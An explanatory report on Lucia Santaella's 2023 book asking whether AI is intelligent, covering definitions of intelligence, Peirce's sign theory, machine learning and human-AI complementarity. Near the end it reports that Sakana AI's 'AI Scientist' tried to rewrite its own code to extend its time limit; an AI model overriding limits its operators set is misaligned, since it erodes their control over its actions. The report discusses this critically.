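# Lucia Santaella's "A inteligência artificial é inteligente?" (2023) and the concept of machine intelligence

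## What does the book ask, and which definitions of intelligence does it compare?

*A inteligência artificial é inteligente?* ("Is artificial intelligence intelligent?") is a short philosophical book by the Brazilian scholar Lucia Santaella. Edições 70, an imprint of Almedina Brasil, published it in São Paulo in March 2023. Computer scientists have used the name "artificial intelligence" (AI) since the 1950s for programs that do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face or playing chess. The book asks whether the word "intelligence" is accurate. Santaella answers yes, but says machine intelligence differs in kind from human intelligence. The answer depends largely on how the word is defined, because only some definitions include machines.

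Santaella is a full professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo (PUC-SP), where she coordinates the Centre for Peirce Studies. She specializes in semiotics, the study of signs and how they produce meaning, and particularly in the work of the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce (1839–1914). In an interview with Ormaneze (2024), *O que pode a inteligência artificial?*, she said that specializing in Peirce is very lonely in a part of the world that prefers French philosophers. She also writes on media, technology, literature and art. According to the author's note in her essay *Novos dilemas da IA* (2024), she had published 57 books, edited 34 more and won the Jabuti, Brazil's main literary prize, four times.

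The book's contents pages and the publisher's description are freely available. The best open source for the detailed reasoning is Santaella's article *A expansão artificial da inteligência humana* (2023), published in the journal of the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG). The article cites the book and defends the same thesis. Some of the groundwork is in the introduction to *Neo-humano* (Paulus, 2022), Santaella's long history of human cognition.

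### The date and the order of the argument

Santaella probably wrote most of the book before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, or just as it appeared, so the title is probably not a response to the chatbot. The book came out about four months after the release, but the cataloguing number on its imprint page, 22-139431, suggests that it was registered in 2022. A section of the earlier *Neo-humano* also has exactly the same title.

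The contents list does not mention generative AI, which Santaella and Kaufman, in *Generative artificial intelligence as humans' fourth narcissistic wound* (2024), describe as AI that produces original content by synthesising text, images, sound, video and code from large databases. Santaella wrote a separate small book on ChatGPT in 2023, which Ferraro and Coelho reviewed in *Há como deter o ChatGPT?* (2024). In *Novos dilemas da IA*, Santaella says the thesis of *A inteligência artificial é inteligente?* was about predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. The book's case for machine intelligence therefore did not depend on fluent conversation.

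The eight chapters build on one another. Chapter 1 introduces chips, data, algorithms and the rival "tribes" of AI research. Chapters 2 and 3 discuss consciousness, first in the cognitive sciences and then in Peirce. Santaella compares definitions of intelligence in chapter 4 and turns to Peirce's account in chapter 5. Chapter 6 covers human learning, and chapter 7 covers machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to data. Chapter 8 weighs humans against algorithms and ends with a section called "Balanço final" (final reckoning).

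### One chess program, several verdicts

Chapter 4, whose title translates as "AI and the quarrel over intelligence", has sections on human intelligence as a model, theories of human intelligence, and intelligence as AI specialists define it. The last section takes up eight of the chapter's sixteen pages, and the other two about three each. In *Neo-humano*, Santaella states that there is no consensus on the definition of intelligence, and in the UFMG article she adds that the adjective "artificial" only increases the difficulty.

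Chess programs show why the choice of definition matters. People long took skill at chess as a mark of a good mind, but chess programs can be built in very different ways. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through vast numbers of positions and scored them by criteria that its engineers had worked out with grandmasters. DeepMind's AlphaZero, presented in 2017, started with only the rules and trained a neural network by playing against itself.

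Both programs fail an anthropocentric definition, which takes human intelligence as the only or the standard case. However skilled they are, they have no body and no life outside the board. A milder version still uses humans as the model but measures intelligence by how many human abilities a machine reproduces. In the UFMG article, Santaella lists these abilities as learning, the use of knowledge, reasoning, self-correction, problem solving, perception, language, planning and the handling of objects. A chess program plans and solves problems but cannot hold a conversation or pick up a pawn. It meets this definition only partly, and because the list doesn't specify how many abilities are enough, people could still disagree about whether the program is intelligent.

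The book's headings name no psychologist, so the psychological definitions of human intelligence that follow are background rather than Santaella's own selection. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and inferred a single general ability behind the scores. A program with only one skill shows no such ability. Howard Gardner rejected the idea of a single ability in the 1980s. He defined intelligence as the capacity to solve problems, or create products, that matter in one or more cultural settings, and distinguished at least seven fairly independent kinds. Chess matters in many cultures, so Deep Blue technically meets this definition, although Gardner was describing people. Miranda's overview of the research, *A inteligência humana* (2002), treats intelligence as a plural concept that marks adaptive behaviour. Deep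 Blue does less well by this standard, because if tournament organisers changed how the knight moves, human players would adjust within minutes, while Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it.

AI research produced a symbolic definition of intelligence as the capacity to produce and manipulate symbols in order to solve problems. Santaella's UFMG article traces it to researchers who, from the 1950s onwards, looked for the formal conditions of cognition in any animal, machine or human. They assumed that software is largely independent of hardware, so an explanation of intelligent behaviour need not mention what the system is made of. They also pictured the mind as a set of symbolic representations under syntactic rules. On this view, thinking is the mechanical ordering of symbols, and a brain is one possible system for doing it. Santaella connects the definition with the work of Allen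 Newell and Herbert Simon and of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

Deep Blue passes this test easily. It represents pieces and squares by symbols and applies rules to them to find a move. AlphaZero is a harder case because it runs a conventional search over legal moves but evaluates positions with a neural network. Santaella, following the Brazilian philosopher João de Fernandes Teixeira, describes such networks as units that excite or inhibit one another without using symbols or rules for manipulating them. If taken strictly, the definition that first allowed machines to be called intelligent therefore excludes the part of AlphaZero that learns, and with it most of the AI that Santaella has in mind. It could hardly be her final definition, and in the article she treats it as a stage in the history of the concept.

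Two broader definitions avoid the problem by ignoring inner workings. In *Neo-humano*, Santaella prefers the definition by the American AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who describes intelligence as the quality that enables an entity to function appropriately, and with some foresight, in its environment. She notes that humans, animals and some machines can have this quality, and she is willing to include smartphones. A chess program's environment is tiny, but the program functions well in it and looks ahead, so both Deep Blue and AlphaZero qualify.

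The other definition comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whom Santaella cites in the UFMG article. For Russell, an entity is intelligent to the extent that it does the right thing, meaning that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Santaella stresses that this principle applies to people and machines alike. Both programs again qualify, and the definition has the further merit of allowing for degrees of intelligence, so a program that blunders is less intelligent, at least at chess, than one that does not. But a chess program's engineers chose checkmate as its goal, so its objectives are its own in a weaker sense than Kasparov's are. Someone who thinks that an intelligent being must set at least some of its own goals will not accept Russell's definition, and Santaella's use of it in the article does not answer this objection.

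She still has a good reason to want a definition this wide. She places the AI debate within a larger movement in philosophy and the sciences away from treating humans as central, and she cites work on intelligence in animals and plants. A plant manipulates no symbols and would do badly on any psychologist's intelligence test, but it arguably functions appropriately in its environment. Anyone who accepts the idea of plant intelligence has given up both the human and the symbolic standards, and needs another reason to exclude machines.

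The publisher's description of the book, available on BookBeat, places Santaella in this group. It mentions researchers seeking renewed, non-anthropocentric definitions of intelligence, and defines intelligence as above all a skill of performance, a matter of how one acts to reach goals, "provided it passes through the sieve of ethics". The part about acting to reach goals is very close to Russell's definition, but neither Russell's definition nor Nilsson's includes a condition about ethics. The description also calls learning the mainspring of intelligence, and learning becomes the deciding test later in the argument.

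### Can a swindler be intelligent?

The ethical condition has odd results if read literally. A swindler who deceives a bank for ten years can plan, adapt, read other people well and reach a goal. Most people would call the swindler both intelligent and wicked, and would find it strange to hear that the wickedness cancels the intelligence. Similarly, a chess player who hides a phone in the washroom and consults a program during a tournament gets the same moves the program would give an honest student at home. If ethics is part of the definition, the program is intelligent when the student uses it but not when the player uses it to cheat.

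Santaella's other writings make it hard to accept the literal reading, that whatever fails the test of ethics is unintelligent by definition. In the introduction to *Neo-humano* she observes, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that growth in collective intelligence does not guarantee greater wisdom, and that intelligent systems are not inherently good. She also writes that human intelligence cannot cope with its own poisons. None of this would make sense if intelligence had to be ethical. The definitions she discusses in the UFMG article do not include an ethical condition either, and she raises ethics there at the end, in connection with regulation.

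The condition more likely concerns what people should accept from intelligent systems, and the publisher's one-sentence summary probably merged two separate ideas. The book's contents list gives this some support. The chapter on machine learning ends with a heading on "human protagonism" and "ethical entanglement", which suggests that ethics enters with the people around the machine. Santaella argues explicitly in *Novos dilemas da IA* that humans choose the architectures, train the algorithms and set the targets, and that investors and developers owe society an ethical account of the result. On this reading, cheating with the program in the washroom is the cheat's fault and doesn't make the program any less intelligent.

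### Simulating the human

Another difficulty is that Santaella wants to free intelligence from the human standard, but her own definition of AI seems to use human intelligence as the model. In the UFMG article, she defines AI as the simulation of processes of human intelligence by computer systems.

The two definitions serve different purposes. Santaella presents the simulation definition as a brief and fairly consensual formula, drawn from what many texts on AI have in common. It describes what engineers set out to do. A person can accept that engineers took their ideas from human minds and still deny that likeness to humans makes the product intelligent, just as aircraft designers can study birds without believing that flight requires feathers. In the same article, Santaella argues that it makes no sense to deny intelligence to AI merely because its forms of intelligence differ from ours.

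The word "simulation" in the definition of AI is a bigger problem than the word "human". A sceptic can accept that AI simulates intelligence and still conclude that it isn't intelligent, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Some simulations, however, do produce the real thing. For example, a computer that simulates a clerk adding up figures does add them up. Santaella needs intelligence to be like addition in this respect, but defining AI as simulation cannot show that it is. Russell's definition can, if one accepts it, because a program that achieves its objectives by simulating a strategist has still achieved them. Santaella's position therefore rests on the view of intelligence as performance, and she could drop the definition of AI as simulation without weakening it.

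### Intelligence without consciousness

Santaella argues that consciousness and intelligence are different things, though she accepts that they are thoroughly intertwined in human beings. This distinction addresses the objection that a chess program, however well it plays, lacks the main thing because it is not conscious and does not enjoy winning. She discusses consciousness before intelligence in the book, and in the UFMG article she calls the confusion of the two the first great source of muddle in public debate about AI. In her view, AI researchers work on intelligence and can leave consciousness to philosophers, psychologists and perhaps one day neuroscientists.

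Santaella takes her description of consciousness from Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who separates two aspects. One is the subjective feel of experience, which philosophers call qualia, such as the redness of red as each person senses it. Two people can agree that a tomato is red without knowing whether their experiences of it are the same, and formal systems have trouble capturing this subjective feel. The other aspect is the sense of self. People experience the world in a unified way, with themselves in it, rather than as tens of millions of neurons firing.

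The most important claim for Santaella's argument comes from Daphne Koller, a computer scientist known for work on machine learning. Koller thinks even a general or superhuman AI could do without consciousness, because an incredibly intelligent system may have "nothing to do with an inner consciousness". Santaella adds that Alan Turing had already held consciousness to be unknowable. Turing's position in his 1950 paper on thinking machines was more modest and supports her argument better. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but thought nobody had to solve that mystery before asking whether machines can think.

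Koller states a conviction without proof. Her remark, like those of Tenenbaum and Russell, comes from *Architects of Intelligence*, the writer Martin Ford's 2018 collection of interviews with people at the forefront of AI. Santaella is drawing on this group when she writes of "a certain consensus" among researchers. They are well placed to say what their own field studies, but whether unconscious performance deserves to be called intelligence is a philosophical question, and building neural networks gives them no special authority on it.

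Santaella's own argument in the UFMG article is that consciousness is an inner phenomenon, which makes it hard to share between minds and equally hard to detect in other animals, while human intelligence is both inner and outer. People share intelligence through languages and through systems of coding outside the mind, which makes it collective. *Neo-humano* develops this argument at length, tracing how human beings, whose brains could not go on growing inside the skull, stored memory and thought in cave paintings, writing, printed books, cameras and finally computers. She sees signs as the connection between all these, since signs can exist equally well in minds and in devices, and her account of why that should amount to intelligence depends on Peirce.

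Distinguishing intelligence from consciousness helps Santaella because a dispute about intelligence can appeal to evidence that a dispute about consciousness lacks. Nobody can inspect the inner life of a chess program, or of a bat, but anyone can play through the program's games. Still, something can carry human intelligence outside the body without being intelligent itself. A printed manual of chess openings contains centuries of human thought about the game, but unlike a chess program, it cannot find a move that its author left out.

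## What does Peirce's theory of signs say about intelligence in machines?

Santaella, following Peirce, judges intelligence by how signs act. The presence of signs can't be what makes a chess program intelligent, because a manual of chess openings contains signs too. The headings of her book's two Peirce chapters closely match those of two of her journal articles. Chapter 3, like *Mente e/ou consciência em C. S. Peirce* (Santaella, 2016), has sections on "one, two, three", on the three elements of consciousness and on consciousness as a bottomless lake. Chapter 5 shares its headings on the action of the sign and on degrees of intelligent action with *A concepção ampliada da mente segundo C. S. Peirce* (Santaella, 2019). The articles are therefore the best guide to the two chapters' reasoning, though the book may differ in detail.

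### Quality, reaction and mediation

Peirce wanted to list the elements present in every experience. His method, which he called phenomenology, was to describe whatever appears to the mind, real or imaginary, before any science explains it. He found three elements, all present when someone reading in the next room hears a kettle whistle. The shrill tone has a quality of its own, whether or not anyone knows where it comes from. Peirce calls this firstness, a quality or feeling taken by itself. The whistle also interrupts the reader, who can't choose not to hear it. This is secondness, the reaction or resistance of one thing against another. The reader then takes the whistle to mean that the water has boiled, because kettles whistle when water boils. This is thirdness, or mediation, in which a general rule connects the noise with the water.

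The kettle is this report's illustration. Santaella's own examples include yellow for firstness, since neither words nor other colours can explain it, and a fork in a road for thirdness, since a fork needs three paths. *Introdução à Semiótica Peirceana*, by Lima and Ferreira Junior, cites Santaella's book for the categories and describes them similarly, as unmediated experience, reaction and representation.

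Peirce held that some relations among three things cannot be broken down into relations between pairs. His standard example is giving. If Ana puts a book down and Bruno picks it up, each has a relation to the book, but Ana has not necessarily given it to Bruno. A gift needs a rule or understanding that links all three. Much of the dispute about machine intelligence is over whether anything in a computer has this three-part form, or whether each state only causes the next.

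### The bottomless lake

Consciousness, too, has three elements in Peirce's account. Feeling is the bare awareness of a quality at an instant, without recognition or comparison. "Altersense" is the awareness of something other than oneself, and includes sensation and will. "Medisense" is the awareness of a process, which joins moments in time and makes learning and thought possible. These terms are awkward because they place thought in consciousness as well as in mind. Santaella answers that consciousness and mind coexist but that different categories dominate them. Consciousness is mainly feeling, or firstness, while mind is mainly thirdness, because it works through signs. She bases her contrast between inner consciousness and shared intelligence on this distinction.

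Peirce compared consciousness to a bottomless lake in which ideas hang at different depths. Perceptions fall on the surface like constant rain, and self-consciousness reaches only a thin layer at the top. An idea rises when attention or a related idea pulls it up, and sinks again when the pull stops. Each level has limited room, so raising some ideas pushes others down. Ideas connected with a purpose float more easily. We reason deliberately by holding thoughts near the surface long enough to examine them. Peirce admitted that the image was extremely vague but thought it very apt.

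The lake supports Santaella's case because most of it is out of sight. Someone who goes to bed stuck on a crossword clue may wake up with the answer. If ideas can combine below the level of awareness, then awareness can't be what makes a process mental. Peirce thought the German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann had proved that unconscious mind exists, and he believed that consciousness accompanies mind only in some cases. But the crossword solver is conscious at other times, and the lake has a surface, so the image doesn't show that a mind could exist without ever being conscious.

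Chapter 3 of the book ends with a section on consciousness and the brain. *Computadores eletrônicos como agentes semióticos autônomos*, Gazoni's 2019 doctoral thesis at PUC-SP, includes Peirce's best-known remark on the brain. Peirce wrote that if a psychologist cut out part of his brain and he could no longer express himself, the psychologist would conclude that language was located there. But stealing his inkstand would also have stopped him from continuing his argument, so he called his faculty of discussion "equally localized in my inkstand". Gazoni adds that hardly anyone can multiply two hundred-digit numbers without pencil and paper. However, an inkstand does not itself think, and neither does the manual of chess openings.

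### From sign to interpretant

Santaella needs Peirce's theory of signs to account for a mind that doesn't belong to a human. A sign stands for something else, its object. The object determines the sign by constraining what the sign can be. Boiling water makes a kettle whistle, and a shirt's colour determines which word truthfully describes it. The sign then produces an interpretant, an effect or further sign that refers to the same object. If someone hears the kettle and thinks "the water is ready", that thought is an interpretant. It is about the water, which the person has neither seen nor touched, and the water has shaped it through the whistle.

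The thought can then act as a sign itself. The reader calls out "Tea?", and someone else fetches the cups. Peirce calls this process semiosis. It could go on forever in principle, but Santaella notes that it mostly stops once it reaches its goal.

Her definition requires neither a human interpreter nor a brain, and she tests it on plants. The sensory data that reach a plant are the object, the plant's integration of the data is the sign, and its appropriate behaviour in response is the interpretant. But the definition may be too easy to satisfy. An electric kettle switches itself off because steam heats a metal strip, which bends and trips a switch. Anyone could call the boiling water the object, the bent strip the sign and the tripped switch the interpretant, so finding three parts and labelling them is not enough.

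### Why sign action counts as intelligent

Santaella also requires that sign action be directed to an end. A billiard ball goes wherever the impact sends it, but Peirce describes a cook who wants an apple pie, in a passage quoted by Nöth (2024) in *Cognição, compreensão e algoritmos*. She takes whichever good apples are nearest in the cellar, because any good ones will make the kind of pie she wants. Peirce calls this final causation, in which a general type of result guides the process but leaves the particular steps open. Each step still has an ordinary physical cause, but those separate causes don't explain why the steps lead to a pie.

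Peirce also looked for this pattern outside human purposes, in processes that tend towards a final state and cannot run backwards. He thought "teleological" might be too strong a word for them and suggested "finious". Chance plays a part in these processes, so they can go wrong, just as a cook can fail to make a pie. A billiard ball has no end to reach, so its motion cannot fail in this way.

Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees. Santaella refers to a scale in an unpublished manuscript by Peirce, which the philosopher Helmut Pape analysed. The scale rises from mechanical action to quasi-purposive action, action governed by mind at its most stupid, quasi-intelligent systems, animals and finally fully intelligent systems. A process ranks higher the more it can control its own course by correcting itself and choosing among alternatives. A passage quoted by Gazoni illustrates the upper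 levels. A person can acquire self-control through training, then become their own trainer, then judge the training by a moral rule, and then improve the rule. Peirce thought that humans surpass animals more in the number of these levels of self-control than in versatility.

The lower levels involve what Peirce called the "quasi-mind". Romanini, in *Semiose, Inteligência e Inferência Ativa*, explains this as rudimentary mental action in systems that are not human or even biological. Santaella finds intelligence in a pollen grain that fertilises a plant, a bird's flight, the immune system, computer programs and phone apps. Three years earlier, she had written that mind is very probably present in the purely physical universe and "with all certainty" in the intelligence of machines.

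Santaella attributes a form of action to crystals and apps, but denies that this is panpsychism, roughly the view that everything has some kind of mental life. The denial is fair, since she doesn't attribute feelings to them. Peirce went further and called matter "effete mind", meaning mind so bound by habit that its behaviour has become physical law. Santaella's argument about machines doesn't depend on this claim.

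Nöth cites pages 98 to 106 of Santaella's book for the claim that a sign in the form of a general rule is an intelligent agent. Those pages begin with the section on why the action of the sign is intelligent action. An algorithm is a general rule, so Nöth's citation is the clearest evidence that the book applies Peirce's theory to computers.

### A spam filter at work

A spam filter (not an example from the book) illustrates the dispute. A message arrives: "You have won a prize. Click within 24 hours." The filter converts the words, the link and the sender's address into an estimated probability that the message is junk. The estimate is 0.97, above the threshold of 0.9, so the program labels the message "spam" and moves it to the junk folder.

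The message is the sign. Its object is the fraud behind it, which explains why the message mentions a prize and a deadline. The label and the move to the folder are the candidate interpretant. Nöth analyses a similar case differently, in which a camera replaces the doorman of a block of flats. He treats the face-recognition algorithm as the sign, the set of photographs and the rule that only photographed residents may enter as its object, and admitting the person or reporting a stranger as its interpretant. Both analyses leave open whether the output is an interpretant or only the last effect in a causal chain.

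The filter's label could be called a mere effect because each electrical state causes the next, from the message's arrival to the junk folder, and an engineer could describe every step without mentioning fraud. But this description leaves out that the label can be false, which a mere effect can't be. If the filter sends a dentist's reminder to the junk folder, the label is false even if every circuit worked perfectly. A sceptic will reply that it is false only by the standards of the user, who knows what junk is and wants to see the dentist.

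A spam filter that blocks every message containing the word "lottery", because a programmer put the word on a list, will go on doing so however many legitimate messages it blocks. It belongs near the mechanical end of the scale, with the electric kettle. Another filter adjusts its scoring when the user clicks "not spam". The facts about a message can then correct its label, and the correction changes how the filter labels similar messages the next day. By Santaella's standards of self-correction and change of habit, that label is an interpretant, though of a low grade. Even this filter has little self-control, since it can't conclude that catching one more fraud isn't worth losing a dentist's reminder.

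### Calculation or interpretation?

Barbosa (2026), who teaches law, uses Peirce to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hermenêutica dos signos e algoritmos*. Language-processing systems turn words into numbers, adjust weights and calculate which word is likely to follow another. Barbosa considers this statistics with the appearance of meaning, not semiosis. The argument rests mainly on a definition by Peirce, in which a sign stands to somebody for something. Barbosa takes that "somebody" to be an embodied person with a history. Barbosa also argues that interpretation is open-ended while machines give closed answers, and that it makes little sense to credit a system with interpretation when its own makers can't explain its results. A further concern is that talk of machine interpretation moves responsibility from judges and doctors to algorithms.

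As a reading of Peirce, the argument from "somebody" is weak. In a 1908 letter to the English philosopher Victoria Welby, Peirce said he had put the words "upon a person" into a definition of the sign as "a sop to Cerberus", because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. Barbosa cites two of Santaella's early books in support, but not the 2019 article or the 2023 book, where she takes the opposite view. Closed answers do not settle the question either, because much human semiosis also ends when it reaches its goal, as when someone asks the time and gets an answer. As for opacity, Nöth points out that nobody knows exactly what happens in a doorman's brain when he recognises a resident.

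The best reply to Barbosa is that lived experience may be necessary only for higher degrees of semiosis, not for all semiosis. Someone who once lost their savings to a fraud will read "You have won a prize" with a dread that no filter has, and the idea of degrees allows for a difference that large. But the reply assumes that statistical processing and human interpretation belong on the same scale, which Barbosa denies.

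One part of Barbosa's objection still holds. A system trained only on text meets its objects through more text, whereas Peirce's theory also requires secondness, the resistance of facts. Romanini makes this resistance central to intelligence, in which a mind or quasi-mind forms an expectation, meets a surprise and revises its hypothesis. By this test, a language system that runs code it has written, gets an error message and rewrites the code differs from one that only continues a paragraph, because it meets resistance from something other than text about code. Romanini is cautious about neural networks, saying that they can emulate certain properties of symbols, mainly by forming habits from statistical patterns. Lima and Ferreira Junior similarly see generative AI as a primitive form of "thought" or signification, without human consciousness, but in their short paper they propose this reading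 more than they argue for it.

Gazoni's thesis, which Nöth supervised, takes a position between Barbosa's and Santaella's. Gazoni treats anything with an identifiable bundle of habits as an agent, and defines learning as a change of habit. A chair's habits are the laws of nature, which never change, so a chair doesn't learn. A computer can change its behaviour with every new program while its mechanism stays the same. But in an ordinary automatic program, each state compels the next. Gazoni describes this as secondness, with thirdness reduced to the machine's table of rules. He therefore proposes a program that revises its habits, tests hypotheses and consults its user when an instruction is vague. The thesis sketches the design and leaves most of its implementation to later research.

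Santaella could reply that a minimum of thirdness still puts the ordinary program on the scale. Being compelled at each step can't rule out semiosis altogether, since Gazoni's improved program would also run on a computer. Gazoni relies partly on interaction, because a machine that waits for a person's choice doesn't have its whole course fixed in advance. A spam filter similarly depends on its user's corrections.

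Nöth gives the most confident yes, and accuses opponents of a double standard. Nöth asks why only the cook is an agent if a cook and a machine in a cake factory follow the same recipe, written by somebody else. The comparison shows that following someone else's rules doesn't disqualify the machine as an agent. But the cook can also taste the filling and decide that the recipe is wrong, so a difference of degree remains between them.

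Nöth also answers the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a closed room producing correct Chinese by following rules without understanding a word. Nöth argues that, for Peirce, understanding a sign means producing an interpretant. This doesn't refute Searle, who would say that the written answers leaving the room are not interpretants for anyone inside it. A more modest answer, based on the idea of degrees, is that the rule-following may be a low grade of sign action without amounting to what a Chinese speaker means by understanding.

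### Crystals, kettles and programs

If sign action is intelligent action, lacking neurons or feelings does not by itself make a machine unintelligent. How intelligent it is depends on what it can correct and how much control it has over its own conduct. But the criterion is very broad, since Santaella says that even the most rudimentary sign action shows at least a drop of intelligence, and she follows Peirce in including the growth of crystals. She can answer that she means to show continuity, and that degrees of intelligence provide the necessary distinctions. Even so, readers learn very little about AI from a "yes" to her title's question if the same answer applies equally to crystals.

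One problem is that Santaella treats movement towards an end and the tendency to learn as the same test. A crystal grows towards a regular form but doesn't learn from growing badly. An electric kettle boils water but can't learn that its owner prefers it at 80 degrees. If movement towards an end is enough, both are intelligent and the word loses most of its use. Requiring learning from error would exclude both, along with the chair and the manual of chess openings, but would still include AlphaZero and the spam filter that adjusts. Deep Blue would be a doubtful case, because its engineers did most of the learning between matches.

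## Why does Santaella conclude that AI is intelligent?

Santaella rests her answer on learning, the subject of the book's last three chapters. She gives the same argument in brief in the UFMG article:

1. Learning is at the heart of the abilities that make up intelligence.
2. AI algorithms learn. They also organise themselves, correct their errors and reach their targets.
3. AI algorithms are therefore intelligent, although their intelligence differs from ours.

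"Yes, AI algorithms are intelligent," Santaella writes, "primarily because they learn, self-organise, correct their errors and reach their targets."

Learning could be essential to intelligence without being enough for it, just as an engine is essential to a car but can't drive anywhere on its own. Santaella's argument therefore also needs the premise that anything that learns is intelligent to some degree. How plausible that premise is depends on what the learning consists of.

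### How a network corrects itself

Santaella relies for the technical side on the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who sorts AI researchers into five tribes: symbolists, connectionists, evolutionaries, Bayesians and analogisers. She judges that the connectionists have had the most success. They build artificial neural networks, in which simple units pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths, called weights. A network learns by changing its weights. The hard part is finding out which connections caused an error, and connectionists use backpropagation to do this.

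The smallest possible network (not Santaella's example) has one weight and multiplies its input by it. If the weight is 0.5 and the input is 2, the output is 1, but the trainer may have wanted 2. Engineers usually measure the error as half the squared difference, here ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5. They then use calculus to find the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. This rate is the difference times the input, (1 − 2) × 2 = −2. Because it is negative, a slightly larger weight would reduce the error.

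The program moves the weight in that direction by a fraction of the slope, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and the output rises to 1.4. Repeating the step gives outputs of 1.64 and then 1.784. Each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining difference, so the weight approaches 1.

The error can be passed back only if there is more than one weight, so suppose a second weight of 1 multiplies the result of the first. The output is still 1 and the difference still −1. The second weight received an input of 1, so its slope is −1 × 1 = −1, and it rises to 1.1. The first weight affected the output only through the second, so its slope is the difference times the second weight times the original input, −1 × 1 × 2 = −2, and it rises to 0.7 as before. The output is now 1.54. If the second weight had been 0, the first would not have been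 corrected, because changing it would not have affected the output. Large networks do the same calculation through many layers and billions of weights, with an extra factor for the non-linear function that each unit applies.

These few steps involve error correction and progress towards a target, but not self-organisation, because there is only one weight. In a large network trained on photographs, however, units in the middle layers come to respond to edges, wheels or faces, although no engineer programmed them to do so.

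### Does everything that learns count?

Few people would call the one-weight program intelligent, even though it learns. Santaella can place it near the bottom of her scale of degrees, but then learning alone doesn't show how high a program ranks. That depends on how many kinds of things it can learn and whether learning one task helps it with another.

A sceptic can also object that "learning" changes its meaning between the two premises. Santaella divides her chapter on human learning into traditional theories, constructivist theories, additional theories and the sciences of learning. The choice among them matters because schools in psychology define learning differently. Behaviourists defined it as a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, and the one-weight program meets that definition. For constructivists such as Jean Piaget, children learn by acting on the world and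 rebuilding their ideas when these fail. A toddler who calls every four-legged animal "dog" has to form a new category when it meets a cow. The one-weight program can only change a number, so it can't form a category.

It is easy to show that machines learn in the behaviourist sense, but hard to see why that kind of learning should be central to intelligence. Learning in the constructivist sense is easier to connect with intelligence, but harder to show in machines. Large networks fall between the two, since engineers fix their structure but training produces internal categories that nobody designed. Santaella's argument is therefore stronger for large networks than for simple filters.

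Learning can also stop. Engineers usually freeze a network's weights before the public uses it, and a frozen AlphaZero learns nothing from its games. Santaella describes human intelligence as alive and metabolic, which implies continuous learning. If all intelligence required that, AlphaZero would have lost its intelligence when its training ended, even though it still plays as well as it did then. Similarly, a person whose brain injury prevents new memories from forming can still solve a crossword. It seems better to treat learning as the usual source of intelligence, and as good evidence of it, than as intelligence itself.

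### The two sides of the scales

Chapter 8, whose title translates as "The weights on the scales of intelligence", opens with how early in life children learn. Santaella then sets out what counts in favor of humans and of algorithms, discusses the weaknesses of each, and looks for similarities in how they learn. She gives five pages to imagination, creativity and emotions before her final assessment.

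In comparing humans with AI, the UFMG article emphasises the human body, which is regulated by hormones, gets tired, needs sleep, and is inseparable from a mind that often torments itself. Santaella doesn't treat all this as a defect. She calls emotions a chemical machine that adjusts our priorities and sometimes overrides reasoning in an emergency, as when someone doing the household accounts smells smoke and stops. People also have common sense, because they live in a world of facts that can strengthen or hurt them. They can imagine, anticipate, feel and judge changing situations, whereas AI, she writes, "only responds to the available data".

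Machines, on the other hand, find patterns in more data than any person could read, and they don't get tired. Santaella finds it paradoxical that humans and AI can each do what is hard for the other. Roboticists call a version of this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make a computer play draughts well than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

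Santaella concludes that human and artificial intelligence complement each other. Following Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, she expects AI to amplify human intelligence as machines amplified physical strength, without replacing it. But this forecast doesn't follow from the difference between the two. Horses and tractors have very different strengths, and farmers used both for a time, but tractors still replaced horses. The two kinds of intelligence will remain complementary only while each can do something useful that the other can't do as well or as cheaply.

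### Growing outside the skull

The idea of amplification is part of Santaella's older thesis that human intelligence has been growing outside the skull since the invention of writing. In *Neo-humano* (2022), she divides this process into seven cognitive revolutions: speech, writing, the printed book, mass culture, the media culture of video recorders and cable television, digital culture, and the present culture of data and AI. The philosopher Andy Clark had already argued that the mind extends into tools. Santaella objects that Clark doesn't explain what connects the mind to the tool, and proposes that signs do.

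Santaella (2023) presents a short version of the thesis in the article *Inteligência contínua*, where she traces the idea to reading the biologist Jacques Monod in her youth and repeatedly watching the film *Blade Runner*. She separates "sensory machines", such as the camera and the phonograph, which amplify sight and hearing, from "cerebral machines", or computers. She argues that with AI, cerebral machines have begun to simulate the attributes that constitute intelligence, though she refuses to call this growth progress.

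The thesis that AI extends human intelligence can't alone show that AI is intelligent, because a tool can extend a human ability without having it, as a telescope extends sight but doesn't see. Santaella needs the argument from learning to show that AI is more like a crane, which extends human strength and does lift things itself. She can consistently call AI both an extension of human intelligence and a distinct kind of intelligence if the first description concerns where AI comes from and the second concerns what it can do. Similarly, a pupil's intelligence is her own even though it owes a great deal to her teachers.

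### Who sets the target?

In the one-weight example, a person decided that the right answer was 2, and Santaella accepts that people set the targets for AI generally. This weakens her argument less than it may seem to. A pupil who solves a textbook problem shows as much mathematical ability as one who invented the problem, though the second pupil also shows an ability to choose a goal and judge whether it is worth pursuing.

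Some prompts that researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote in 2026 for their model, Claude Mythos, show people supplying that ability. The model found mathematical flaws in HAWK, a digital-signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the encryption standard AES, though neither flaw affected systems in use. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the prompts in July. One researcher complained that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and kept telling this one not to switch to an easier target. The people provided the ambition and the model found the flaws, which is very close to the partnership Santaella predicted.

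Systems do choose their own intermediate goals, sometimes unwelcome ones. In *Novos dilemas da IA*, Santaella discusses the AI Scientist, a program for automating research from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In tests, it tried to rewrite its code to extend its time limit instead of making the code run faster. She compares this with living things' wish to survive, and with the androids of *Blade Runner* who attack their maker for giving them short lives. A simpler explanation is that more time would help the program finish the experiment, which requires no wish to survive. But its developers hadn't expected it to choose this method, so a person can set a system's final goal without determining every choice it makes to reach it.

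### Deductive, or inductive?

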